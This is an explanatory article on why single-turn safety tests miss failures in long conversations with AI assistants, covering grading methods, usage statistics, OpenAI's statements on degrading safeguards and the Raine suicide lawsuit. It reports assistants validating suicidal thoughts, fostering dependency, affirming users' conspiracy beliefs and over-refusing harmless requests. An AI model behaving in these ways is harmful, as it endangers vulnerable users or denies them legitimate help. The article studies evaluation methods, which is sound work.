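# Single-turn safety tests and long conversations with AI assistants

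## What single-turn tests measure and why most safety tests use them

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer messages in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers test these models for safety before release. Safety here mostly means that the assistant withholds help that could injure someone but still helps when a request only sounds dangerous.

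Most safety tests are single-turn tests, which send the model one message and grade its reply. People also have long, personal conversations with assistants, and in August 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, said that its safeguards can become less reliable in these conversations. So it matters how well a good single-turn score predicts a model's safety in a long conversation.

### How an assistant produces a reply

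A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply to it. When the user sends a new message, the software gives the model one long text. This text usually opens with the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions and which the user normally does not see. All the earlier messages and replies follow in order, and the new message comes last. The model writes its reply piece by piece as a continuation of that text.

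In symbols, let *s* be the system prompt, *u*₁ the user's first message, *a*₁ the reply to it, and so on. The model's input at turn *t* is then

*s*, *u*₁, *a*₁, *u*₂, *a*₂, …, *u*ₜ

At the first turn, the input is only *s* and *u*₁, or *u*₁ alone if the tester leaves out the system prompt. Single-turn tests use this input. By the twentieth turn, the input contains nineteen of the model's own replies. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, point out that earlier requests, partial concessions and unsafe replies stay in the input and may influence what the model writes later.

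### The test, step by step

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, publishes its procedure in some detail. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released with the model in September, covers each of the steps below.

First, the testers write prompts. Anthropic has one set of clearly harmful requests, in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and another of acceptable requests on the same sensitive subjects. For disordered eating, the harmful set includes requests for calorie targets below safe levels, while the acceptable set includes questions about treatment and recovery. In December 2025, Anthropic also described a separate group of ambiguous prompts for its tests on suicide and self-harm, including fiction, research questions and indirect expressions of distress.

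Next, the testers send each prompt in a new conversation and collect the replies. Anthropic does this twice, once without a system prompt, as outside programmers reach the model through the API (the interface for connecting their own software), and once with the system prompt of its consumer site, claude.ai.

Then a person or another model judges whether each reply was acceptable. When there are thousands of replies, the grader is usually a model. In an October 2025 addendum to its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI described using language models to check that a reply contained nothing its policies disallow. Testers choose how strictly to grade, and that choice affects the score. For example, Fable 5.1 sometimes refused a drug-related request but then gave related practical detail in the name of reducing harm. Many of those replies actively discouraged drug use, but Anthropic grades conservatively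 and flagged them. A more lenient grader would have given the same replies a higher score.

Finally, the testers report rates. Fable 5.1 gave a harmless reply to 94.67% of the harmful prompts without a system prompt and to 99.53% on claude.ai, which uses one. For the acceptable prompts, Anthropic reports over-refusal, which means declining an acceptable request. That rate was 0% without the system prompt and 0.34% with it. Both kinds of rate are needed, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful prompts and be useless. The rates also depend on the configuration tested. Adding the system prompt cut the failures on harmful prompts by a factor of about eleven, but the model then refused roughly one acceptable request in 300.

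### Why developers test this way

The most obvious reason for using single-turn tests is that they take fewer resources. A single-turn test needs one reply per prompt, and the list of prompts fixes what the test covers, whereas a conversation can branch at every turn. Salmani and Lewis tried to cover every branch of short conversations. The model wrote two replies to an opening prompt, a second copy of the model, playing the user, wrote two follow-ups to each reply, and both sides continued in this way. By the sixth reply there were 2¹¹, or 2,048, paths, which the researchers judged to be the practical limit. Their longer conversations ran to 51 replies. A complete tree would have had 2¹⁰¹ paths, about 2.5 × 10³⁰, so they followed a sample of single paths instead.

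A fixed prompt is also repeatable, so testers can send the same words to ten models, or to next year's model. In a live conversation, the user's second message depends on the model's first reply, so conversations with two different models soon diverge.

Single-turn tests are also easier to grade, because the grader only has to compare one request and one reply with a policy. In a long conversation, someone has to decide whether a late recovery makes up for an early mistake, and what counts as a mistake varies with the subject. Anthropic uses a different grading guide for each risk area in its conversation tests and warns readers not to compare scores between areas.

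The statistics are also simpler. If the prompts are independent, a rate *p* measured on *n* prompts has a 95% margin of error of roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). On one Anthropic test set of 300 harmful prompts about elections, the model scored 99.67% without a system prompt, which corresponds to one failure. The formula gives a margin of about 0.65 percentage points, close to the 0.66 that Anthropic reports. Replies within one conversation are not independent, because each becomes input to the next, so 300 replies from ten conversations will generally give a less precise estimate than 300 replies to separate prompts.

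Written prompts also let testers cover situations that rarely appear in a sample of ordinary use. OpenAI gave this reason in July 2026 for using synthetic prompts to test GPT-Live, a family of voice models. The prompts concentrated on areas where OpenAI expected its existing models to do worst, so a 95% score would not mean that one user message in twenty gets a harmful answer in ordinary use.

Of the advantages of single-turn tests, comparability between models has held up least well in practice. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) examined 29 releases of leading models and found that only 16 came with any quantitative safety results. Eleven of those 16 relied at least partly on undisclosed data, which outsiders cannot run on competing models. Anthropic also revises its tests between releases, so its figures for the same model can differ from one system card to the next.

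### Test sets, past and present

Röttger and colleagues found 144 openly available safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. Nine dated from 2020 or earlier and 59 from 2024. The early ones dealt mainly with social bias, and several suited models that could do little except continue a text. In RealToxicityPrompts (2020), for example, the model receives the beginning of a passage, and the test measures how toxic its continuation is. As chat assistants spread, questions and instructions became the main format, used in 88 of the 144 datasets. XSTest (2024) tests for over-refusal as well as unsafe answers. SORRY-Bench, which *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) describes among the newer sets, has 440 prompts, ten for each of 44 categories of unsafe request.

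Röttger and colleagues sorted the datasets by format and purpose, not by number of turns, so their review doesn't give the exact share that are single-turn. Salmani and Lewis, who surveyed the literature in 2026, write that most safety evaluations still assess replies to individual harmful prompts. Röttger and colleagues did find that very few of the datasets contain natural exchanges between users and models. About half are hand-written, mostly by the researchers who published them, and the prompts may not resemble anything a person in distress would send. Röttger and colleagues also object that the growing attention to deliberate attacks overlooks vulnerable people who mean no harm.

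Researchers still use the older sets. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026), a study of small language models, draws on XSTest and on SALAD-Bench, a 2024 collection with 21,318 base questions. Large developers have partly moved on because their models were scoring near the maximum. OpenAI explained in the system card for GPT-5.6 that its earlier standard tests had become "relatively saturated". It now reports Production Benchmarks, built from difficult cases in real use where its existing models were not yet giving ideal replies. The items are conversations, so the scores are not strictly single-turn.

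Developers now publish multi-turn tests alongside single-turn ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on challenging prompts, multi-turn attacks, and mental-health conversations with simulated users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports single-turn and multi-turn results separately. Where both kinds of score exist for the same models, they only partly agree. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) ranks a group of models on isolated requests and again on continuing conversations. The rank correlation is 0.73, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. GLM-4-32B rose from sixth place to first, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth. A single-turn score is therefore evidence of how safe a model is in conversation, but it isn't enough to determine which of two models is safer to talk to at length.

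### One question in two conversations

Suppose a user asks how much of a common painkiller an adult can safely take in a day. As a first message, this is an ordinary question. A good reply gives the maximum dose from the package leaflet, mentions conditions that lower it, and perhaps suggests asking a pharmacist. A refusal would count as over-refusal.

Now suppose that the same user wrote, ten messages earlier, that they could see no reason to go on. The conversation then moved to work, bad sleep and a headache, and now the user asks the painkiller question in the same words. To reply acceptably, the assistant has to return to the earlier message, ask directly whether the user is thinking about suicide, and point them to a crisis line or someone they trust. It is debatable how much dosing information the reply should also include, since the headache may be real. But giving only the figure,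 which was a good answer in the first conversation, would ignore a warning in this one.

A single-turn grader sees only the last message and the reply. Two conversations can have the same last message and reply but require different verdicts because their earlier messages differ. Single-turn tests leave out those earlier messages by design, so no grading rule based only on the last message and the reply can be correct for both conversations.

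Developers already write rules of this kind. The claude.ai system prompt tells Claude to avoid precise diet and nutrition figures once a conversation shows signs of disordered eating, so whether Claude should answer a question about calories with a number depends on the conversation. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra also reports improvement in severe cases where the danger comes from the broader context rather than an explicit request.

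A tester could put the despair and the painkiller question into one message. This would be a useful single-turn prompt, but an easier one, because the warning sign is right beside the question. The case studies in *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a test set of conversations that include images, show what can go wrong in longer conversations. A Claude Opus model gave a well-explained refusal to the openly unsafe message, but could still treat later messages as standalone questions about sports science. Claude Opus 4.5 also failed by being too cautious, declining to help with general safety checks in a separate, harmless conversation.

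A tester needs a multi-turn test to catch the painkiller mistake, because it grades the model's behaviour over several turns of conversation. The user's messages may come from a simulated user, which is a language model told to play a person with a given background, aim and manner. In a prefill test, the model instead continues an existing conversation and treats the earlier assistant replies as its own.

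Results are reported as a reply-level rate, which is the share of individual replies that the grader judged safe, or a conversation-level rate, which is the share of conversations in which the model behaved acceptably throughout. If the assistant handles the first five turns well and then gives the bare figure on the sixth, the reply-level rate counts five successes and one failure, while the conversation-level rate counts one failed conversation.

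Escalation is a gradual rise in the risk or emotional intensity of what the user says or asks, for example from tiredness to hopelessness. Drift is a change in the model's behaviour over a conversation that the latest message alone does not explain. Drift is not always a fault. For example, an assistant may have good reason to respond to the painkiller question with concern, even if it would have given a stranger the number.

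## How long and how personal real conversations are

Most conversations with AI assistants are short, and most are not about the user's private life. Long, personal conversations are a small share of the total, but the size of that share depends on whether researchers count conversations, messages or people.

### Turn counts in real chats

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes a free website that gave visitors access to OpenAI's models if they agreed to let the researchers record and publish their chats. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the site collected about a million conversations from some 205,000 internet addresses. The mean length was 2.52 turns, with about 59% ending after one turn and 3.7% going beyond ten. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from about the same time, holds a million conversations from a site where visitors could try 25 models. Their mean length was 2.02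 turns.

Both samples leave out people who wouldn't talk to a chatbot while being observed, and someone who wanted to talk about a divorce had good reason to go elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues sorted a sample of WildChat's opening messages by task and found that 62% were requests for writing help or creative writing.

For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used the Internet Archive to find chats that people had made public through share links in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. The 142,808 conversations had a mean of 4.62 turns and a median of 2, though some had hundreds. These users weren't writing for researchers, but they chose which chats to share and probably left out the embarrassing ones. ChatGPT supplied 72% of the sample and Claude less than 1%.

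Length also varies by product. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) analysed part of the ShareChat data. Conversations with Perplexity, a search-oriented assistant, had a median of one turn and a mean of 1.6. Those with Gemini had a median of three and a mean of 11.2, so a few very long conversations must have pulled the mean up. Very long conversations are rarer in customer service. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) examined 4,000 real customer chats and found a median of three turns and a 95th percentile of ten. It also used simulated users, but their chats stopped at eight turns, so none were as long as the longest real chats.

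Some researchers exclude the longest conversations from their analysis. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) covers about 88,000 chats from ShareGPT, an early collection of shared ChatGPT chats. The study counts each message as a turn, and some chats had more than 700 messages, or about 350 exchanges. The researchers suggest that these users never opened a new chat when they changed the subject. They left 8,412 outliers, nearly a tenth of the collection, out of their charts. This is reasonable for describing a typical chat, but it removes the conversations in which safeguards have to hold over the most messages.

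Public collections may also be a poor guide to how people use a commercial service. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how the company let three outside groups test their research questions on WildChat before applying them to Claude conversations. Some questions that sorted WildChat well produced misleading categories for Claude conversations, because WildChat has more casual and creative use.

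### Counting turns instead of conversations

An invented example shows how much the unit matters. Suppose that 1,000 conversations have the following lengths.

| Length of conversation | Conversations | Share of conversations | Turns | Share of turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 turns | 900 | 90% | 1,800 | 38% |
| 10 turns | 90 | 9% | 900 | 19% |
| 200 turns | 10 | 1% | 2,000 | 43% |
| All | 1,000 | 100% | 4,700 | 100% |

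The longest 1% of conversations contain about 43% of the turns. A tester who reads 100 random conversations will see one of these long ones on average and has a 37% chance of seeing none, while a random sample of 100 turns will include about 43 from them. Of the 4,700 replies, 1,900 (40%) come after the tenth turn.

These invented conversations have a median of 2 turns and a mean of 4.7, very close to ShareChat's figures, but 43% is not an estimate for ShareChat. If 600 conversations had 2 turns each, 300 had 8 and 100 had 11, the median and mean would be the same, but the longest 1% would hold only about 2% of the turns. Working out how much use happens late in long conversations requires the whole distribution of lengths, or at least its upper end.

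A conversation can be long without being personal. A 200-turn chat could be someone's account of a failing marriage or a year of recipes and spreadsheet formulas.

### How much of it is personal

The main evidence on everyday use of ChatGPT is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers and the Harvard economist David Deming. It classified a representative sample from the consumer product, which about 10% of the world's adults had adopted by July 2025. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts the size of the analysis at 1.5 million conversations. The study doesn't cover use of the same models through an employer's account or another company's app.

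Deming explained in his newsletter, forklightning, that the team classified individual messages because many people have a single never-ending conversation that jumps between topics, so one label for all of it would mean little. Since a message often lacks context, the classifier also received the ten messages before it. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that is more than 47 million. UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that games and role-play made up another 0.4%.

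A classifier given ten messages of context can probably identify the topic, but it can miss distress. If a user mentions despair and asks about painkillers forty messages later, the classifier has only the question and some unrelated chat.

Anthropic got a similar figure by counting conversations. *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) drew on about 4.5 million random conversations from free and Pro accounts over 13 days in April 2025. It classed 2.9% as affective, which covers interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, and sexual or romantic role-play. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. Anthropic first removed requests to produce content, including fiction, so the 2.9% would probably not include a user who dealt with a bereavement by having Claude write stories about it. The study also covers only adults and only Claude,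 which Anthropic trains to discourage romantic role-play. Use of companion apps may be quite different.

A year later, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) put guidance-seeking at about 6% of conversations. The newer study counted anyone who asked what they should do in their own life, including about money or a legal problem, so its figure doesn't mean that personal use doubled. Health and careers accounted for 53% of the guidance-seeking conversations and relationships for 12%.

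Neither study gives a distribution of lengths for its personal conversations, but the 2025 one describes those with 50 or more user messages, which Anthropic says were not the norm. People used them to work through psychological trauma or conflicts at work, discuss philosophy, or collaborate on creative projects. Anthropic also noticed that longer coaching and counselling conversations sometimes turned into companionship, which the user hadn't come for. A tester who sorted conversations by their first message would misclassify these.

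Some of the most worrying conversations are long. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. About one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. A model also summarised groups of similar conversations. In one group, Claude affirmed users' beliefs that they were victims of surveillance or conspiracy, over roughly 30 to 50 or more exchanges. In another, it wrote people's romantic messages, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. These groups contain only conversations that classifiers had already rated as concerning, so they can't be used to estimate how often long conversations become serious cases.

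Distress is much more common on products that invite people to talk about it. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,000 conversations from consenting users of Ash, a mental-health app. Several of the researchers, including the lead author, work for the app's maker, Slingshot AI. A language model screened the conversations for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. The study reports three missed cases, which it gives as 0.38% of the flagged conversations. This implies that the model flagged about 800 conversations, or 4% of the total.

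### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives estimates for ChatGPT at both the user and message levels.

| Sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit indicators of potential planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent) |
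| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at the time, according to a press report that Sharma and colleagues cite. On that basis, 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week and 0.07% is about 560,000. The three groups overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once.

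The user figures are higher than the message figures because a user is counted after a single message with the sign. The share of all messages with a sign equals the share of users who show it, times the number of messages those users send relative to the average user, times the fraction of their messages that contain it. For attachment, the last two factors must multiply to 0.03 / 0.15, or 0.2. If these users write as much as everyone else, a fifth of their messages show attachment. If they write five times as much, one in 25 does. The published figures fit either case, but the two would need different tests. The same calculation doesn't work for suicide, because the message figure includes implicit indicators and the user figure doesn't.

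OpenAI warns that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers, and that its estimates may change materially. For example, suppose that 100 messages in a million show signs of psychosis, and that a classifier catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will flag about 1,090 messages, about 1,000 of them by mistake, giving a reported rate of 0.11% when the true rate is 0.01%. Halving the false alarms would cut the reported rate almost in half, even if nobody's behaviour changed. Researchers can correct for this if they know the error rates, but for rare events they need to know them very precisely.

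In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used classifiers to detect emotional cues. In part of the work, they marked a conversation as positive if any message in it triggered the classifier. They note that this produces more false positives in long conversations, and they ran a separate analysis to adjust for it. If the classifier wrongly flags each message with probability *q*, independently of the others, it wrongly flags a conversation of *n* messages with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *q* at 0.1%, that is 0.2% for two messages and 18% for 200. Some of the apparent link between length and distress could therefore come from the measurement, so researchers who report such a link should say how they accounted for this.

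### When the same person comes back

Suppose someone opens a new chat every evening for a month, writes two messages about the same trouble, and closes it. A dataset will contain thirty conversations of two turns each. If the person's messages become more hopeless from week to week, no single conversation will show the escalation. The opposite case is one chat that continues for weeks, like the one Allan Brooks, a Canadian user, had with ChatGPT.

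Randomly sampling conversations makes it hard to identify repeat users. The *Appendix* to Anthropic's 2025 study of support and companionship reports at most 1.15 conversations per user in any affective category. The company takes this to mean that its results did not come mainly from a few heavy users, but adds that such users may still exist. If a study samples one conversation in 100, a person with 30 conversations has a 74% chance of not appearing in the sample and only about a 4% chance of appearing more than once.

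The 2026 guidance study filtered its million conversations for unique users, which left about 639,000. This stops frequent users from dominating the percentages, but it discards the evidence that they came back. For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single transcripts. The outside groups that Anthropic admitted in 2026 each received results from about 250,000 conversations, but according to Anthropic's *Appendix* on that programme (2026), each study draws a separate random sample and the programme doesn't support following people over time.

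Phang and colleagues tracked about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode for three months, using automated classifiers so that nobody had to read the conversations. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional cues. An average over all conversations would hide these users. The researchers selected participants for how much they used voice and analysed only English conversations, so the study provides little evidence about people who type to ChatGPT every night. The difference between voice and text users could be large, because in a preliminary sample most of the emotional cues appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text.

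The same project included a 28-day trial in which 981 people had 31,857 conversations, or about 32 each. Participants were told how to use the assistant, so this isn't a natural rate of use, but it shows that one person can have dozens of separate conversations with an assistant within a month. People who used the assistant very heavily also reported more signs of dependence, although this correlation can't establish which led to the other.

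ChatGPT's memory can store details from earlier chats, and the software can then add them to the model's input in a new one. If *m* is the stored material, the input at the first turn becomes *s*, *m*, *u*₁ instead of *s*, *u*₁. A usage study will still record the new chat as having one turn, even if *m* reflects weeks of conversation. A single-turn test with no stored memory leaves out *m*, so it doesn't reproduce what the model receives when a regular user starts a new chat.

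## What developers have said about safeguards in long conversations

On 26 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. Two months later, it estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations. OpenAI gave no measurements with the first statement and few details of the test behind the second.

### The August 2025 post

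OpenAI made the acknowledgement in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a post about people who turn to ChatGPT in a crisis. The post first described existing protections. Since early 2023, OpenAI had trained its models not to give self-harm instructions, and to respond with sympathy and steer people towards help. In the United States, ChatGPT referred people who expressed suicidal intent to the 988 crisis line. Separate classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, blocked replies that went against this training. During very long sessions, ChatGPT also suggested taking a break.

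OpenAI wrote that these protections work more reliably in "common, short exchanges" and can sometimes be less reliable in long ones, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as the exchange grows. In its example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might eventually give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

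OpenAI's word "degrade" is best understood as meaning that safety training has less influence on a reply when the conversation before it is long. The numbers a model learned in training stay the same during a conversation, and only the input changes, growing with every turn.

The hotline example doesn't show that the length of the conversation caused the bad answer. ChatGPT might have answered the same message just as badly at the start of a new chat, for instance because the wording hid the danger. To find out, a tester would have to send the same message at the start of one conversation and late in another. OpenAI's post doesn't include such a comparison, a failure rate, or the length at which the problem begins.

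OpenAI also said that its classifiers had failed to block some content, usually because they rated it as less serious than it was. This weakness isn't specific to long conversations. It means that when a harmful reply reaches a user, the classifier may have failed as well as the model.

The company said it was also researching how to keep behaviour safe across several conversations, so that the model still responds appropriately when someone who expressed suicidal intent in one chat later starts another. A fix that works only within a single chat would do little for someone who starts a new one every evening.

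### The Raine lawsuit

OpenAI published the post on the day Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the death of their son Adam. He was a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) described the case as the first of its kind against OpenAI. A family had brought a similar suit against Character.AI, another chatbot company, in 2024, and the judge had let most of the claims proceed. OpenAI didn't name Adam Raine in the post but referred to "recent heartbreaking cases". The company said it had planned to publish more after its next major update but felt it was important to do so now.

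The Raines allege that their son Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding suicidal thoughts to it by November. According to their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), they allege that GPT-4o, the model he used, made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that it gave him practical help in ending his life. Their legal claims include wrongful death, product liability and negligence (Insurance Journal, 2025).

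The Raines later amended their complaint to accuse OpenAI of shortening its safety testing and weakening its self-harm guardrails to keep users engaged, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. They also allege that OpenAI instructed the model not to "change or quit the conversation" when a user discussed self-harm.

OpenAI denied responsibility in a November 2025 court filing. The company called the death a tragedy but argued that it "was not caused by ChatGPT", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI's lawyers said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it. They also said he had told ChatGPT that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help. Jay Edelson, the family's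 lawyer, called the filing "disturbing" and told Insurance Journal and other outlets that OpenAI was trying to find fault with everyone else, including Adam.

The 100 referrals don't show whether ChatGPT's other replies were acceptable. OpenAI's own example from August has a correct referral early on and a harmful answer later. Whether any reply caused Adam's death is a separate question that depends on much more than the chat history.

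Each side has also objected to how the other presents the evidence. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said the original complaint included selected portions of the chats that needed more context. It gave the transcripts to the court under seal, which keeps them from the public. In December 2025, OpenAI added that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed and that OpenAI would follow the court's decision on what to make public.

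In its *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated the Raine case with eleven others so that one judge could handle them together. OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. The order also paused all twelve cases until a trial judge was assigned. One of the other plaintiffs is Allan Brooks, whose chat with ChatGPT went on for weeks.

Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the proceeding. In August 2026 he approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December the number of coordinated lawsuits had reached 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service,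 which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, published the same day, says the families are still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

OpenAI's public statements about safety have become a legal issue. Eight state attorneys general sued the company in October 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge in the eight suits is that OpenAI made unfounded claims that harmful products were safe. A court that considers this charge may have to examine the evidence for those claims.

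### The October 2025 result for long conversations

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI reported on a test of the weakness it had described in August. It had updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October. For the test, it created a new set of difficult long conversations based on real-world scenarios and chose ones that were more likely to cause failures. OpenAI estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in longer conversations. In a chart caption, it wrote that the conversations involved requests for self-harm or suicide instructions and that the October model's safety "holds up better over long conversations".

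The text of the post doesn't give the number of conversations, their length or the rule for grading them. It also doesn't give the previous model's score on the same set, so the 95% figure alone can't show how much the update helped.

The most important omission is the grading rule, because "95% reliability" could describe very different results. If the test had 100 conversations of 20 turns each, and 100 of the 2,000 replies were unsafe, the reply-level rate would be 95%. The conversation-level rate would also be 95% if all the unsafe replies came from the same five conversations, but it would be zero if every conversation contained one unsafe reply.

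The estimate's precision depends on the number of conversations. If OpenAI counted whole conversations, a 95% score has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points with 50 conversations and 1.4 points with 1,000. "Maintained" suggests that the rate stayed above 95% as the conversations grew, but a model that stays reliable for 20 turns may not do so for 200, so how far the result extends depends on the length of the conversations tested.

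The subject of the test also matters. An assistant could refuse every request for harmful instructions and still agree with a user's delusion or encourage someone to withdraw from their family. The Raines allege that ChatGPT gave their son practical help and isolated him from the people around him. A test of whether an assistant refuses requests for harmful instructions would address only the first allegation.

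### Scores on the wider mental-health tests

OpenAI gave more detail about three other tests, each with more than 1,000 difficult conversations. An automated grader scored the August and October versions of GPT-5 on them. Clinicians separately compared the October version with the older GPT-4o. OpenAI also estimated how much less common undesired replies had become in real use.

| Subject | Automated score, August model | Automated score, October model | Estimated fall in undesired replies in real use | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians |
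| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% | 65% | 39% (677 replies) |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 65% | 52% (630 replies) |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% | about 80% | 42% (507 replies) |

OpenAI made these tests deliberately hard by selecting examples that were likely to produce undesired replies, so that its models would not yet score close to 100%. It warned that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

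The estimates for real use are relative, so they don't give a failure rate for ordinary traffic either. A 65% fall could take the rate of undesired replies from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%, and OpenAI didn't publish the starting point. For self-harm, the company linked the fall to additional safeguards as well as the improved model. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), it had announced that it would send some conversations with signs of acute distress to models that spend longer reasoning before they answer. Some of the improvement in real use may have come from such rerouting.

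The choice of examples can also exaggerate the gain from one model to the next. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with the October post, lists tests on the same subjects among OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, which draw on cases that its existing models handled poorly. If two models each fail on 5% of all prompts, but on different ones, a test made from the first model's failures would score the first near zero and the second near 100%, although neither is safer overall. The clinicians found smaller improvements than the automated grader did, even though their baseline was an older model. I would give the clinicians' figures more weight as evidence of how much the replies had improved, though they too come from difficult conversations.

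The addendum has scores for thirteen categories of disallowed content but none for long conversations. In the post, 27% and 92% are rates of compliance with OpenAI's "desired behaviors". The addendum has what appear to be the same results, 0.273 and 0.926, but defines them as the share of replies without content that OpenAI's policies disallow. That could be a lower standard, since a reply can avoid disallowed content and still overlook someone's distress.

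For self-harm, the two sets of figures don't match. In the addendum, the score for replies to users who express intent rose from 87.4% to 93.3%, and the score for replies to requests for instructions rose from 80.5% to 89.0%. Both August scores are higher than the 77% in the post, so averaging them can't produce that figure. OpenAI may have used different conversations or a stricter rule, but it didn't explain the difference.

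OpenAI called long conversations "a particularly challenging setting", yet in its October figures the estimate for them, over 95%, is higher than the 91% on the general self-harm test. The two tests use different examples and perhaps different grading rules, so the gap between their scores can't show how conversation length affects ChatGPT's safety.

Clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71–77% of the time, which OpenAI described as fair reliability. Two people who each approved half of the replies at random would agree 50% of the time. An automated grader that always matched one clinician would still disagree with another about a quarter of the time. The automated scores therefore measure how closely the model follows OpenAI's guidelines, which outside experts reviewed, and a particular clinician might approve noticeably fewer of the replies.

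### What OpenAI admitted and what its critics add

OpenAI said that its safeguards can sometimes weaken in long conversations and that its classifiers had missed some harmful content. It didn't say that either problem had occurred in Adam Raine's conversations. It wrote that it had "learned over time" about the effect of length, so it knew before 26 August 2025. It didn't say when it found out, which could matter in court because the plaintiffs in the coordinated cases accuse OpenAI of failing to warn users about the risks.

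Those plaintiffs also make claims that go well beyond OpenAI's admission. In a memorandum filed with the San Francisco Superior Court order, they argue that ChatGPT's design fostered dependency through stored personal details, humanlike mannerisms, flattery and an insistence on continuing the conversation. OpenAI wrote in August that its goal "isn't to hold people's attention". The admission is compatible with either account, since safeguards could weaken in long conversations whether or not the company was trying to keep people talking.

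Casey Newton, who writes Platformer and discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, took the clinicians' ratings as a sign that OpenAI still had "a ways to go". He also criticised a reply that OpenAI had published as an example of good behaviour. In the example, a user says that they like talking to AI more than to real people, and ChatGPT encourages human connection but ends by asking what makes conversations with it easier or better. Newton saw this question as an attempt to keep the user talking. He predicted that some companies will eventually treat emotional dependence as a sign that the product is working. OpenAI's test scores can't confirm or refute that prediction, because it concerns future motives.

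OpenAI's statements are about ChatGPT and don't establish whether other assistants' safeguards weaken in the same way. Developers train their models differently and add their own safeguards, so each assistant needs its own tests. In December 2025, Anthropic published results for multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm. In February 2026, OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* that it was developing new evaluation methods that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

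## How tests of long conversations are built

Testers can examine long conversations in four main ways. They can send a fixed script of user messages, have a simulated user talk to the model, run a prefill test on an existing conversation, or measure the replies that real users receive. The designs differ most in who writes the user's side and whether the user can react to the model.

| Design | What goes in | Who writes the user's side | What the grader usually judges | Main bias |
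| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed script | The same user messages in the same order | Researchers, in advance | Each reply | The user can't react to the model |
| Simulated user | A background, an aim and a manner | A language model, during the test | Each reply or the whole conversation | The user may be unrealistic, or the model may recognise a test |
| Prefill test | An existing conversation with an older model's replies | Usually a real person talking to the older model | The new model's next reply | The older model's mistakes carry over |
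| Live traffic | Whatever people send | Real users | A sample of replies or conversations | Serious cases are rare and hard to detect |

### Fixed scripts

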